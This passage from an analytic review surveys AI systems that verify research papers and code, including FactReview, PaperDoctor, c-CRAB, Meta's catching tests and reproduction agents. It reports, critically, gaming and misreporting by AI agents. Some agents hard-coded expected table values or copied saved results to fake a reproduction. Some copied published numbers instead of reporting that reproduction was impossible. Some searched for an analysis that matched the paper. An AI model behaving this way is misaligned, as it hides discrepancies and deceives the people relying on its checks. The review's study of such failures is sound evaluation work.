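- **A finding tied to a line of code:** "Line 42 of the splitting script assigns visits to the two sets at random, so a patient with several visits can end up in both. Page 5 claims that all test patients are new."
- **A script:** it compares the patient numbers in the two sets and finds that 800 of the 2,000 test visits belong to patients in the training data. It then recalculates the accuracy on the other 1,200 visits, which comes to 84%.

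To check the vague remark, a person has to read all the code that handles the data. The second version takes only a few minutes to check because the person knows where to look, though it could still be wrong, for instance if an earlier line had already removed repeat visits. The script shows directly whether the sets overlap and gives a first idea of how much the overlap matters.

Someone still has to interpret the script's result. The prediction model was right on 1,008 of the 1,200 unshared visits, or 84%, so it must have been right on 792 of the 800 shared ones, or 99%. That looks like memorisation, but patients who are often in hospital may also be easier to predict. A better script would remove the shared patients from the training data, retrain the model and score it on the same 2,000 visits, though this could take far more computing time.

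Evidence for a finding should shorten the time $t$ needed to check it and raise $a$, the share of true findings that people accept. It does not directly affect $h'$, the share of the model's misses that people find. That share could rise if people use the time they save to search the rest of the paper, or fall if they assume that a tool with such well-documented findings has missed nothing.

### A table of claims and evidence

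Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposes that conferences in computational fields examine the code before anyone reads a polished paper. Authors would submit their code and data with a short list of claims, naming the script, the measure and the comparison methods for each. The conference's AI system would rebuild the software environment, inspect the code, run the experiments and extract the results. It would then fill in a table like this one, for an imaginary program that schedules network traffic:

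| Claim | Evidence found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces delays when traffic comes in bursts | Five runs, on synthetic traffic only | Supported within that scope |
| Keeps data flowing when packets get lost | Three runs, and one comparison method failed | Partly supported |
| Works in real 5G networks | No script, measurements or hardware | Unsupported |

*Chen's example, shortened.*

The system would also write a summary for the reviewers, linking each statement to the code and logs. Authors could correct their code or claims, which would trigger a new run, but could not edit the summary. People would still judge whether the work is new and important.

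The third row shows an advantage of this format. Models often fail to notice missing information, but an empty cell is hard to overlook. However, the table covers only the claims authors choose to list. Chen suggests a study with human reviewers but has not run it or built the system.

### FactReview

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that takes ordinary papers as input. A language model first lists each checkable claim and the passage that makes it. Four agents then gather evidence from earlier literature, the paper's derivations, its code and its experimental design. If settling a claim requires running the paper's code, another agent runs it after the user approves the plan and its estimated cost.

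A run counts as evidence only if it uses the same data, measure and model as the claim. When the code crashes, the agent may correct things like software versions and file paths, in at most three rounds, but it may not change the experiment. Each claim then gets one of four labels:

- **Supported:** the evidence is sufficient.
- **Flawed:** there is a problem that no reasonable explanation would remove.
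- **Questioned:** there is a problem that the authors might be able to explain.
- **Unverified:** there is too little evidence to decide.

A language model judges the individual pieces of evidence, but an ordinary program assigns the label by fixed rules. When Yue and colleagues had the language model assign the label instead, using the same evidence and rules, it marked 12.4% of the faulty claims as supported, compared with 6.8% for the program.

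The main test used 300 papers whose claims people had labelled. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had the same verification instructions and could also run code. All three systems in the table used GPT-5.5.

| Outcome | FactReview | Codex | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims labelled Flawed or Questioned | 76.4% | 70.6% | 43.7% |
| Faulty claims labelled Supported | 6.8% | 15.3% | 29.6% |
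| Sound claims labelled Supported | 77.6% | 81.7% | 76.8% |

*Results from Yue and colleagues. Faulty claims are those that the human annotators labelled Flawed or Questioned.*

Running code contributed fairly little to these results. Only 28 of the 300 papers had a code repository. FactReview completed at least one experiment for 14 of them and got usable evidence for eight. On the 28 papers, switching off execution raised the share of faulty claims labelled as supported from 6.5% to 8.0%. Removing the literature search had a much larger effect, lowering recall by 14.6 percentage points across all 300 papers.

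A run can still expose a fault clearly. One paper claimed that written instructions control the look of computer-generated city scenes. FactReview ran the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and the program sent identical descriptions to the part that draws the image. Codex had also questioned the claim, but the single-prompt reviewer had accepted it.

The model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper. For papers with a completed experiment, the total was $14.40, most of it for computing.

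### PaperDoctor

*PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives authors feedback before they submit. Every finding must name a problem, point to a sentence, equation, line of code or outside source, and suggest a correction. The system starts with checks of the writing, figures and references that need few resources, then checks individual claims much as FactReview does. Last, it ranks possible reruns by importance to the paper's main claims. The author sees the estimated computing time and storage and decides which to run. Under a limited budget, important experiments come first, and tests of an existing model come before training a new one.

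One *Nature Communications* paper claimed that a training method had increased recall by almost a factor of two. PaperDoctor recalculated the ratio from the data published with the paper and got 1.14, a calculation that anyone with the data can repeat.

Researchers judged 1,299 of PaperDoctor's findings about 30 of their own unfinished papers and accepted 70.6% as real issues. The rate for individual papers ranged from 23.5% to 97.0%. The researchers accepted 81% of the findings about experimental design but only 42% of those about figures. They also accepted a slightly smaller share of the findings that PaperDoctor had marked as definite errors (67%) than of those it had marked as warnings (71%). A finding that points to a place in the paper is easier to check but can still be wrong. The researchers may also have rejected some valid criticisms of their own work.

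Requiring evidence would change human reviews too. On a separate set of 40 papers, human referees gave evidence for 45.2% of their findings, compared with 2.2% for an AI reviewer that read only the paper. PaperDoctor gave evidence for all of its findings, as its design requires, but used about 50 words for each, compared with 29 for a referee. It averaged 36 to 56 findings per paper, depending on the field, so its reviews would run to about 1,800 to 2,800 words.

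In 47% of the planned reruns, PaperDoctor stopped before running any commands, most often because the released files did not make clear how to run the experiment.

### Tests that fail before a fix and pass after it

Programmers have long used tests, small programs that run code on a chosen input and check the result. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns human review comments into tests to create a benchmark called c-CRAB. In one case, a reviewer had noticed that a function for checking chat keyboards would crash on the malformed input [1] instead of rejecting it. The test calls the function with [1] and checks that it returns "False".

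Zhang and colleagues kept a test only if it failed on the criticised code and passed on the corrected code. A test can fail because the code is wrong, but also because the test itself contains a typing error or cannot find a file. A test with such a fault would normally fail on the corrected code too, so the second condition removes it.

A person reviewing new work has no corrected version to compare it with, so two other studies adapted the rule. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined bug fixes written by AI agents, and *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined changes to Meta's software.

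| Study | Which tests count | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Those that fail on the criticised code and pass on the corrected code | Whether a new revision resolves the reviewer's complaint |
| Guo and colleagues | Those that fail on the code as it was before the proposed fix | Whether the fix adds the missing behaviour |
| Becker and colleagues | Those that pass on the old code and fail on the changed code | That the change altered the program's behaviour, perhaps by mistake |

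*Three versions of the rule.*

Many review comments never become tests. Zhang and colleagues started with 1,313 human comments, of which 595 raised a specific problem that a test could verify. They obtained valid tests for 481 of these and kept the 234 where a coding agent could fix the problem when given the original comment.

Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code under review. The others inspect its text, for example to see whether a certain name appears. One reviewer asked for a type of text field without a length limit, and the test checks for that type by name. Such a test can enforce one reviewer's preference, because it would reject any other solution, even one that worked equally well.

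The coding agent passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests when given comments from one of the four automated reviewers, and 41.5% when given comments from all four. But people rated 77 of 92 sampled comments from the automated reviewers as useful, so these reviewers often raised valid points that the human reviewers had not.

### What failing and passing tests show

Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether small or older models can review the work of a stronger one. GPT-5.4 had written fixes for ten Python projects, and the projects' official tests showed which fixes were right. Many of the wrong fixes were incomplete. One sensible-looking fix was supposed to make the program accept only true and false, but the program still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to true.

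When GPT-4.1 was given an organised summary of the changes, requirements and possible omissions, with no independent check of its contents, it rejected 69% of the wrong fixes and 62% of the correct ones. With the results of the official tests, it classified all 122 fixes correctly, which is less impressive because the same tests defined which fixes were correct. Even with those results, Qwen-2.5 72B rejected 47% of the correct fixes.

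Reviewers normally have no official tests, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write a test for each fix. They kept only the tests that failed on the original code because the behaviour was missing, and ran those on the fixed code. The fix was wrong in 82% of cases where the test still failed, but right in only 30% of cases where it passed.

It is logical to treat the two results differently because, if the test is correct, a single failure proves that the fix does not meet a requirement, whereas a pass covers only the case tested. In the example above, a test that tried the word "yes" would pass even though the program would still accept the number 1.

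The two percentages are weaker evidence for this asymmetry than they seem. Judging from the study's other counts, they come from about 11 fixes that failed their tests and 10 that passed, and 16 of these 21 fixes were wrong. Rejecting every fix would then have been right 76% of the time, not far below the 82% for rejecting only the fixes that failed. On the same counts, nine of the 16 wrong fixes failed, but so did two of the five correct ones. If only one fix in ten had been wrong, the same failure rates would mean that 14% of failing fixes were wrong and 93% of passing fixes were right. With so few tests, the true rates could be very different.

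A failing test is still more useful to a person, because they can examine the input, the expected result and the actual result, and decide whether the test checks for the right thing. A passing test doesn't show them where else to look.

Guo and colleagues used simple automatic checks and the generated tests, then had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the fixes that these left undecided. The system rejected 76% of the wrong fixes but also 66% of the correct ones. The model caused 19 of the 21 false rejections, so most of them came from cases without a decisive test. A conference would do better to send such cases to a person than to rely on a weak model.

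### Asking engineers about changed behaviour at Meta

Becker and colleagues describe the best evidence from everyday work. When an engineer at Meta submits a risky change, a model infers from the code, title and summary what the change should do, then lists ways it could go wrong. It writes faulty versions of the old code to match those risks, and generates tests that pass on the old code and fail on the faulty versions. Meta then runs the tests on the real change. A failure shows that the change altered the code's behavior, which the engineer may have intended.

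Most failures were false alarms. Some tests used badly built stand-ins for other parts of the system, some required items to be in an order that didn't matter, and some failed because a server was down. Rules and language models filtered out many of these, which cut the human screening work by about 70%. Staff then contacted the engineers responsible for the most suspicious changes.

Engineers first received a description of how the behaviour had changed, without any test code, and were asked whether they expected this. From mid-September to the end of October 2025, 41 engineers were asked, and eight of the changes contained real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed no more than a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

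The precision was therefore only 19.5%, even after people had screened the candidates. But at five minutes per question, 41 questions take 205 minutes, or about 26 minutes per bug. At the half hour per alert assumed in the earlier example, they would take more than two and a half hours per bug. So making alerts quicker to dismiss can help as much as making them more accurate. The 26 minutes exclude the time Meta's staff spent screening, and the study had no comparison group to show whether engineers would have found the bugs anyway.

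Scientists could ask a similar question about an analysis: "This change removes 212 patients from the control group. Did you expect that?" An author could answer much faster than an outside reviewer, who does not know what the authors intended.

### Checking a critique by repairing the code

A correct criticism should no longer apply once the fault is fixed, but should still apply after an unrelated change. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2027), submitted to a 2027 conference, uses this principle to filter review comments. Suppose a reviewer claims that a program does not check for empty values. CIVER scores how plausible the claim is for the original code, for a version with the check added and for a version with an unrelated edit. If the claim is correct, the score should fall only for the version with the added check.

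Compared with an unfiltered GPT-5.6 reviewer, CIVER raised precision from 72% to 77% on a set of real code reviews and reduced false alarms per code change from 2.14 to 1.65. Recall hardly changed (58% to 57%). The gain is modest and depends on a trained model's scores rather than a test the reader can run.

Song and colleagues also measured how true and false criticisms affect a coding agent. The agent fixed 61% of 121 software issues without a review, 93% with accurate criticisms, and 53% with false ones. A review tool that still makes mistakes would help less than the 93% suggests. The drop to 53% shows that false criticisms can damage work as well as waste time, at least when an agent acts on them without a person's judgement.

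### What caps an automated audit

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, November 2026) compares checks by ordinary programs with a model's reading of the same material. Dong added known faults to some reports and datasets and left others unaltered. The main program check required every number in a report to match its cited source.

| Material | Flagged by the program check | Flagged by the model |
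|---|---|---|
| 49 reports that disagreed with their own files | 49 | 49 (with the program's findings in its prompt) |
| 25 reports with a wrong result copied consistently into every file | 0 | 23 |
| 74 unaltered reports | 0 | 12 |
| 140 faulty datasets | 92 | 65 |
| 140 unaltered datasets | 0 | 4 |

*Results from Dong. A different program checked the datasets.*

The program checked only whether the files agreed, so it could not catch wrong results that were the same in every file. The model caught most of these by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report had 1000. Together, the two flagged 112 of the 140 faulty datasets, more than either did alone. The model never caught duplicated rows, which a program can find easily.

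Eight of the model's 12 flags on unaltered reports were real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. The experiment used a small amount of material, and no person rated the findings.

Source checks like this one could catch many of the contradictions between papers and logs in *Into the Unknown*. Agents in that study also took real numbers from the wrong experiment, and a check would catch those only if it also confirmed that the cited file belongs to the right run.

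An unclear specification also limits what tests can prove. On general programming tasks, the model missed many programs that failed hidden tests. For 57 faulty programs that no reading by the first three groups of models had flagged, two model raters judged whether the written task settled the right answer, and they agreed in 44 cases that it did not. Similarly, if a paper does not explain how it handled missing values, two reasonable scripts may give different results, and neither result proves that the paper is wrong.

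The wording of the task also changed the results. When the auditor reviewed one step of a scientific program but was shown the whole research problem as the task, it flagged 68.7% of correct programs over eight readings, sometimes objecting that the step did not solve the whole problem. When Dong named the step as the task, the share of correct programs flagged fell to 36.0%, but the share of faulty programs flagged also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

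### Faults that no test expresses

Tests cannot expose some of the most serious faults in research. If a drug trial has no control group, no script can supply the missing patients' data. A script also cannot show that a study asks a trivial question or that its measure of happiness really measures income. Chen makes the same point about code, which can show how researchers calculated a number but not whether their simplified model is acceptable.

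A reviewer can still support such a criticism with evidence. For a missing control group, they can quote the conclusion that the drug works and the passage that describes the only group treated. PaperDoctor does something similar for missing experiments by citing a claim and the table that should have supported it. But a strict rule that every finding must quote the faulty text or come with a failing test would suppress many findings about omissions.

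How much this matters depends on how readily people accept findings without evidence. Suppose a rule removes every finding without a test and keeps a share $s$ of the model's true findings. People accept a share $a$ of the true findings without the rule and a larger share $a_1$ with it. If the rule leaves $h'$ unchanged, it raises joint recall only when

$$s > \frac{a-h'}{a_1-h'}$$

The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment accepted about 89% of GPT-4's findings, and their $h'$ was about 0.22. Even if they had accepted every finding that came with a test, the rule would have raised recall only if it kept at least 86% of the true findings. Under the same assumption, keeping 36% would be enough for people who would otherwise accept only half of the true findings. A strict rule therefore helps most when people have stopped trusting the tool.

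Even with the corrected code, Zhang and colleagues got valid tests for only 37% of all comments, though they got them for 81% of the comments that a test could verify. Most conferences should therefore use evidence to sort findings rather than exclude them. Reviewers could first see findings with a failing test, then those tied to a passage, and then a short list of concerns that need judgement.

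### Effects on human checkers

Yue and colleagues tested FactReview with ten master's and PhD students who had reviewing experience. Three different students reviewed each of 36 papers, one without help, one with a Codex report and one with a FactReview report.

| Help | Known issues reported per paper | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 |
| Codex report | 7.1 | 33.7 |
| FactReview report | 9.4 | 24.8 |

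*Results from Yue and colleagues. The times include reading the report and checking its evidence.*

This is encouraging because reviewers reported 68% more known issues in about a quarter of the time. However, annotators built the list of known issues from claims that FactReview's software had proposed. They removed invalid claims and added missing ones, but the list probably still favours the kinds of problems FactReview finds. The study also does not report how many wrong findings the reviewers accepted.

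Reviewers seem to have left out many of the issues that the tool found. The study's counts imply an average of at least 23 known issues in each fully annotated paper, and FactReview found 77% of the issues in those papers by itself. If the 36 papers are typical, its reports contained an average of at least 17 known issues, and reviewers included at most about half of them. They may have chosen the most important ones, as good reviewers do, or not read the reports to the end.

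The short reviewing time could also be a warning sign. Reviewers with FactReview spent 71 minutes less on each paper than those without help, so they can hardly have spent much of the saved time searching for other errors. Yue and colleagues do not report how many issues people found that the tool's report missed. The study therefore shows that people with FactReview report more errors, but not whether evidence keeps them searching for others.

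The comparison with Codex does not isolate the effect of evidence either, since both tools gathered it. The other studies described here measured authors' opinions, engineers' answers or the performance of models, not how many errors human reviewers catch. A direct test would give reviewers the same findings in three forms: without evidence, with a location and with a script. The experimenters would include some false findings and leave some known errors out of every report. They could then see whether evidence helps people reject the false findings, and whether it makes them more or less likely to find the omitted errors.

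## Tools that rerun the analysis

A script like the one that looked for shared patients tests a single suspicion. A reproduction checker reruns the study's own analysis, so it can also find faults that nobody suspected. FactReview and PaperDoctor rerun the analysis behind selected claims, while other tools try to reproduce whole tables or papers.

Agents have improved quickly at rerunning analyses. In the 2024 experiment reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, 37% of the teams that left everything to ChatGPT reproduced their paper's results. In a 2026 test on other papers, the better of two coding agents reproduced 93% of the results without human help.

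### From the files to a verdict

The checker first has to work out which script produces which table and in what order the scripts run. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a package in which one script creates a dataset and another loads it to draw a figure. Authors don't always state the order, and an agent that runs the second script first gets an error or, worse, a wrong figure.

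Next, the agent installs the programs and add-on packages that the code needs. Scripts often contain paths to folders on the author's computer, and the agent has to change these paths before the scripts will run.

The agent then runs the code and saves the results. Some scripts only display a figure on the screen, so the agent must edit those scripts to save the figure to a file. Such edits are harmless, but an agent could accidentally change the analysis while fixing code that crashes. Zhang and colleagues' system, PaperRepro, therefore edits copies of the scripts and records its changes.

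The agent then matches its output to the published tables. The reproduced table may have extra rows, different variable names or different rounding, so searching for identical text is not enough.

Finally, the agent classifies each difference. Rounding, random variation or a newer software version can cause small differences. Larger ones may come from a missing file, a mistake by the agent or a real conflict between the paper and its code. Only a real conflict is an error in the research, and distinguishing it from the other causes takes the most judgement.

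### Rerunning social-science studies

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex; newer models have since replaced both models. The agents had the code and data but no web access. The researchers had run the code three times and kept only results that came out the same each time. They added ten tasks with missing data or code, where the right answer was that reproduction was impossible.

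In a second round, the agents also got the paper as a PDF:

| Measure | Claude Code | Claude Code with the paper | Codex | Codex with the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Papers with every answer correct | 78.0% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 41.4% |
| Tasks without any answer | 0% | 0% | 17.8% | 12.2% |
| Impossible tasks recognised | 100% | 63.3% | 100% | 90.0% |

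*Averages over three runs, from Alizadeh and colleagues.*

Codex often failed because it could not install a missing package or correct a path, while Claude Code repaired every package that needed it. Memory of the papers probably explains little of Claude Code's success. It did about as well on papers published after its training data ended, and it could name the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers from their anonymised files.

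The paper helped the agents navigate the files, but it also gave them the answers. When reproduction was impossible, the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting the problem. Excluding the ten impossible tasks, Claude Code's accuracy was about 93% without the paper and 96% with it, and some of that gain may also come from copying.

If a fifth of a journal's packages lacked something essential, and Claude Code reported a match for 96% of the complete packages and 37% of the incomplete ones, about 9% of its reported matches would be false. The 37% comes from only ten tasks, so the true rate could be very different. A journal can avoid the problem by withholding the paper until the agent has saved its results.

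Alizadeh and colleagues had removed the packages that didn't work, so the 93.4% measures how well the agent runs working code, not how many published results reproduce. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) ran an AI-assisted workflow on 92 studies that use instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects from observational data. The workflow succeeded from start to finish for 87% of the studies, and incomplete packages caused all the failures.

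Agents do worse when they also have to judge how well a paper reproduces. On REPRO-Bench, a test built largely on papers that people had already tried to reproduce, PaperRepro's scores matched the human scores a relative 21.9% more often than the best earlier system's did. Alizadeh and colleagues cite 36.6% as the best earlier accuracy on this test, which would put PaperRepro at only about 45%.

### Rebuilding the method from the text

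Many papers come without usable code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 papers from economics and political science, giving them only the data, a description of the methods and the results tables with the numbers removed. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, got the sign of an effect right 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing that it was positive. More than 80% of its estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval, which is a much looser standard than reproducing a number exactly.

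The results were weaker in computational materials science, where researchers simulate how materials behave. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, tested whether five combinations of agent and model could reproduce 85 claims from ten papers. Another model scored each attempt from 1 to 5, using expert instructions that the agent never saw, and 4 or higher counted as success.

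The best of the five combinations succeeded on 53% of the claims. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which got 93.4% of the social-science tasks right, was one of the five, so it succeeded on at most 53% here. Agents did worst when they had to rebuild the procedure from the paper's text. They left out steps, departed from the described method or could not keep the specialised software running. The scoring model was slightly stricter than human specialists on 40 attempts that both scored, so the true success rate may be a little higher.

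Such a failed attempt is weak evidence about whether the claim is true. Huang and colleagues chose claims that the original authors knew how to reproduce, so the failures mostly come from the agents' limits or gaps in the papers' descriptions.

### Obstacles that show up in the code

Running code can require expensive hardware. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper check, in which agents read a paper and its code without running anything and listed the obstacles that someone trying to reproduce it would meet. They compared these lists with 7,553 problem reports that users had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, about 1,149 machine-learning papers. The agents could not see the reports.

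GPT-5.5 did best of the four models. For 89.7% of the ICLR 2026 papers, at least one of its first ten findings was related to a user's report, at an average cost of $1.26. But a finding could count as related if it concerned the same group of missing files as the report but named the wrong ones. GPT-5.5's findings exactly matched only 25.4% of the individual reports, and exactly matched or were related to 58.1%.

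More than half of the users' reports were about a wrong setup that did not crash the program. A rerun may produce no error message then, so reading the code can reveal errors that running it would not.

To measure false alarms, Li and colleagues also gave the agents code in which somebody had already fixed a reported problem. GPT-5.5 still flagged the fixed problem for 3.5% of papers. The test is narrow, because an agent could invent ten unrelated problems and still pass.

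### Scripts that regenerate a table

An agent's verdict that a table reproduces is hard to check without reading a long record of what the agent did. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) describes Artisan, an agent that must instead deliver a script to regenerate the table. Anyone can then read the script and run it without the agent.

Artisan reproduced 44 of 60 tables from 23 software-engineering papers, at an average of $0.45 and 48 minutes per table. A standard agent without Artisan's additions reproduced about 14. Baek and Pradel had confirmed by hand that all 60 tables were reproducible, so the 16 failures were due to Artisan. Using Artisan, they also found 20 previously unknown errors in the papers or their code.

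### Discrepancies in 3,460 economics articles

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied a reproduction checker on a far larger scale in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. The working paper, which the US National Bureau of Economic Research published in September, covers 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

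The workflow reruns each article's calculations, compares the results with the published ones and tests how sensitive they are. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78% of the total).

That does not mean that 78% of leading economics articles are wrong. One discrepancy anywhere is enough to flag an article, and an economics article with its appendix can report hundreds of numbers. If each of 300 numbers had a 0.5% chance of not matching, independently of the others, the share of articles with at least one mismatch would be

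$$1-0.995^{300} \approx 0.78$$

The example is invented, but it shows that the rate for articles can be 78% even when nearly all the individual numbers are reproducible. A small difference in an appendix table also adds as much to the total as a reversed sign in the main result, so a journal cannot tell from the total how many conclusions are in doubt.

A flag can also result from an error in the workflow. Schwartz and colleagues use the reproduction step partly to check whether the model has interpreted the original code correctly, and a mismatch may mean that it has not. They improve the workflow as they learn from individual cases and apply each improvement to the whole collection, so the counts will change. By September, they had largely finished the computing for numbers in the articles, but not for those in the appendices.

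To turn the flags into an error rate, people have to check a random sample of them and grade how serious each confirmed error is. A sample of 200 would give the share of correct flags to within about seven percentage points. Checking them at half an hour each would take 100 hours, compared with 1,730 hours for checking one flag in every flagged article.

The sensitivity test measures how much a result changes when a little of the data is removed. In 963 of the 1,908 articles tested, removing a single unit, such as a person or a country, changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. An estimate close to zero can easily double or change sign without affecting the article's conclusion, so the test is more useful for finding estimates that deserve a closer look than for judging the conclusion.

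### What a match proves

If a rerun matches the reported result, the authors probably didn't mistype it or copy it from an earlier version of the analysis. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code, like the one that let the same patients into both groups.

Suppose a survey records a refusal to state one's income as −99, with real incomes in thousands of dollars. Of 1,000 people, 900 give an income, averaging 50, and 100 refuse. A script that forgets to remove the refusals will calculate an average of

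$$\frac{900 \times 50 - 100 \times 99}{1000} = 35.1$$

and every rerun will return 35.1. A reproduction checker would report a perfect match, while a person or model who read the code might notice the missing step.

Similar errors are common in published work. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports on a project in which researchers rechecked 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% of the results were fully reproducible, but about 25% of the studies contained coding errors, not counting minor ones such as missing packages. If the 85% figure also held for whole studies, at least 10% of the studies were reproducible despite a coding error.

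Correct code can also produce a fragile result. A later account of the same project, *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, 2026), reports that 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant when the researchers changed the analysis in reasonable ways.

How much a match proves also depends on where the rerun starts. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), 67 human teams tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from the journal *Psychological Science*. They found that 58.2% of articles were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% were from the raw data. A rerun that starts from the final dataset doesn't test the earlier steps, including data cleaning and decisions about whom to exclude.

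New code gives stronger evidence than a rerun of the original code. An agent that writes its own analysis from the methods description, as in the study by Kohler and colleagues, is unlikely to overlook the same refusals as the original authors. But a mismatch between the results is harder to interpret, because the description may be vague or the agent may have misread it.

### Agents that know the answer

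A match proves even less if the agent knew the number in advance. When Baek and Pradel gave agents the table to reproduce, one agent encoded the expected values in its script so that the script appeared to compute them. Another copied a results file left in the package. Both scripts would have produced a perfect table without any analysis.

Artisan therefore gets the table with question marks in place of the digits. When Artisan submits a script, a program runs it in a fresh environment and compares the output with the real table. A language model then judges whether the script does the analysis or only copies saved results. If some numbers are wrong, the feedback shows which ones are right but not what the others should be.

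This prevents copying, but an agent could still try different versions of an analysis until one fits. Suppose the instructions leave open five either-or choices, such as whether to exclude unusually high values, so that there are 32 possible analyses. If each had a 5% chance of coming close enough to the published number by accident, and the chances were independent, at least one would match 81% of the time ($1-0.95^{32}$). An exact match to many decimal places is much less likely to happen by luck, so a checker should require one wherever the calculation involves no randomness.

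Alizadeh and colleagues found that a prompt that prioritized agreement with the published results could push agents to search for an analysis that produced them. A reproduction checker that did this would hide the discrepancies it should report. A log of every version of the analysis it tried would let a person notice the search.

### An audit that the authors take part in

Mismatches between a rerun and the paper also need checking. During an attempt to reproduce 2,200 papers from ICML 2026, the organisers withdrew a claim that one paper was wrong after they found that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. One of the paper's authors would probably have spotted that mistake quickly.

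*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit that gives authors this chance. The audit covered 36 papers accepted at the conference STAI-X 2026, which did not publish a paper until its authors had resolved every issue.

The authors first filled in a checklist for each table and figure of experimental results, giving the command that produces it, an estimate of how long the command takes, and any parts that nobody could reproduce from the released files, for example because the data are private. An agent running on GPT-5.5 then spent up to 30 minutes on each result. A second agent checked the first agent's evidence and decided whether the authors needed to do anything. A human reviewer had to approve each request before the authors received it. After the authors replied or revised their code, the agents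 checked again, and a human reviewer decided whether to close the issue.

The audit treats failed runs and requests to the authors separately. Of the 133 results, 85 did not run successfully, but only 17 of these led to a request. The others often did not lead to one because a full run would have taken more time or computing power than was available, or because the authors had already explained the limitation. Three of the 48 results that did run still needed action because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

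That made 20 issues in ten papers. Fourteen involved missing code, nine of them in a single paper. All ten teams updated their code and two also revised their manuscripts. Every issue was eventually closed:

| How the issue closed | Issues |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the revised materials successfully | 9 |
| The agent confirmed that the authors had supplied the missing code | 6 |
| The authors clarified further and a reviewer checked | 3 |
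| A reviewer overruled the agent's advice to keep the issue open | 2 |

*Outcomes of the 20 issues, from Dong and colleagues.*

An issue could be closed without the result being reproduced. In the six cases of missing code, the agent found that the files had been added but could not complete a full run. Reviewers also had to correct the agent. In one case, it reported as missing a calculation that a reviewer found elsewhere in the code.

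Dong and colleagues then repeated the first audit on the ten papers with issues, three times with the authors' checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent requested action in 58.1% of its assessments with the authors' checklists and 71.8% with blank ones. Some of the difference must be false alarms that the authors' explanations prevented. But the agent also relied on the checklists to decide where to look. One included an instruction to assemble a table from saved results, and the agent did so in all three runs. In one run with a blank checklist, the agent traced the numbers back to the code that had generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's.

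The agent is anchoring on checklist answers from the people whose work it is checking. A conference could reduce the risk by first running the agent without the checklist, then using the authors' answers to remove false alarms.

The agents spent only 6.34 hours running commands in the first audit of all 36 papers. In the later experiment, a complete first audit took a median of 40 minutes per paper, and the official rechecks took a median of 22 minutes. But people still compared every successfully reproduced figure with the original, approved the requests and read the replies. Dong and colleagues suggest that future audits record how much time this human work takes authors and reviewers.

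The work left to people would matter most at a large conference. If ICML accepted about 27% of its 24,661 submissions, and issues were as common as at STAI-X, auditing the accepted papers would raise about 3,700 issues. The agents could work through the papers in parallel, but a person would still have to approve and close each issue.
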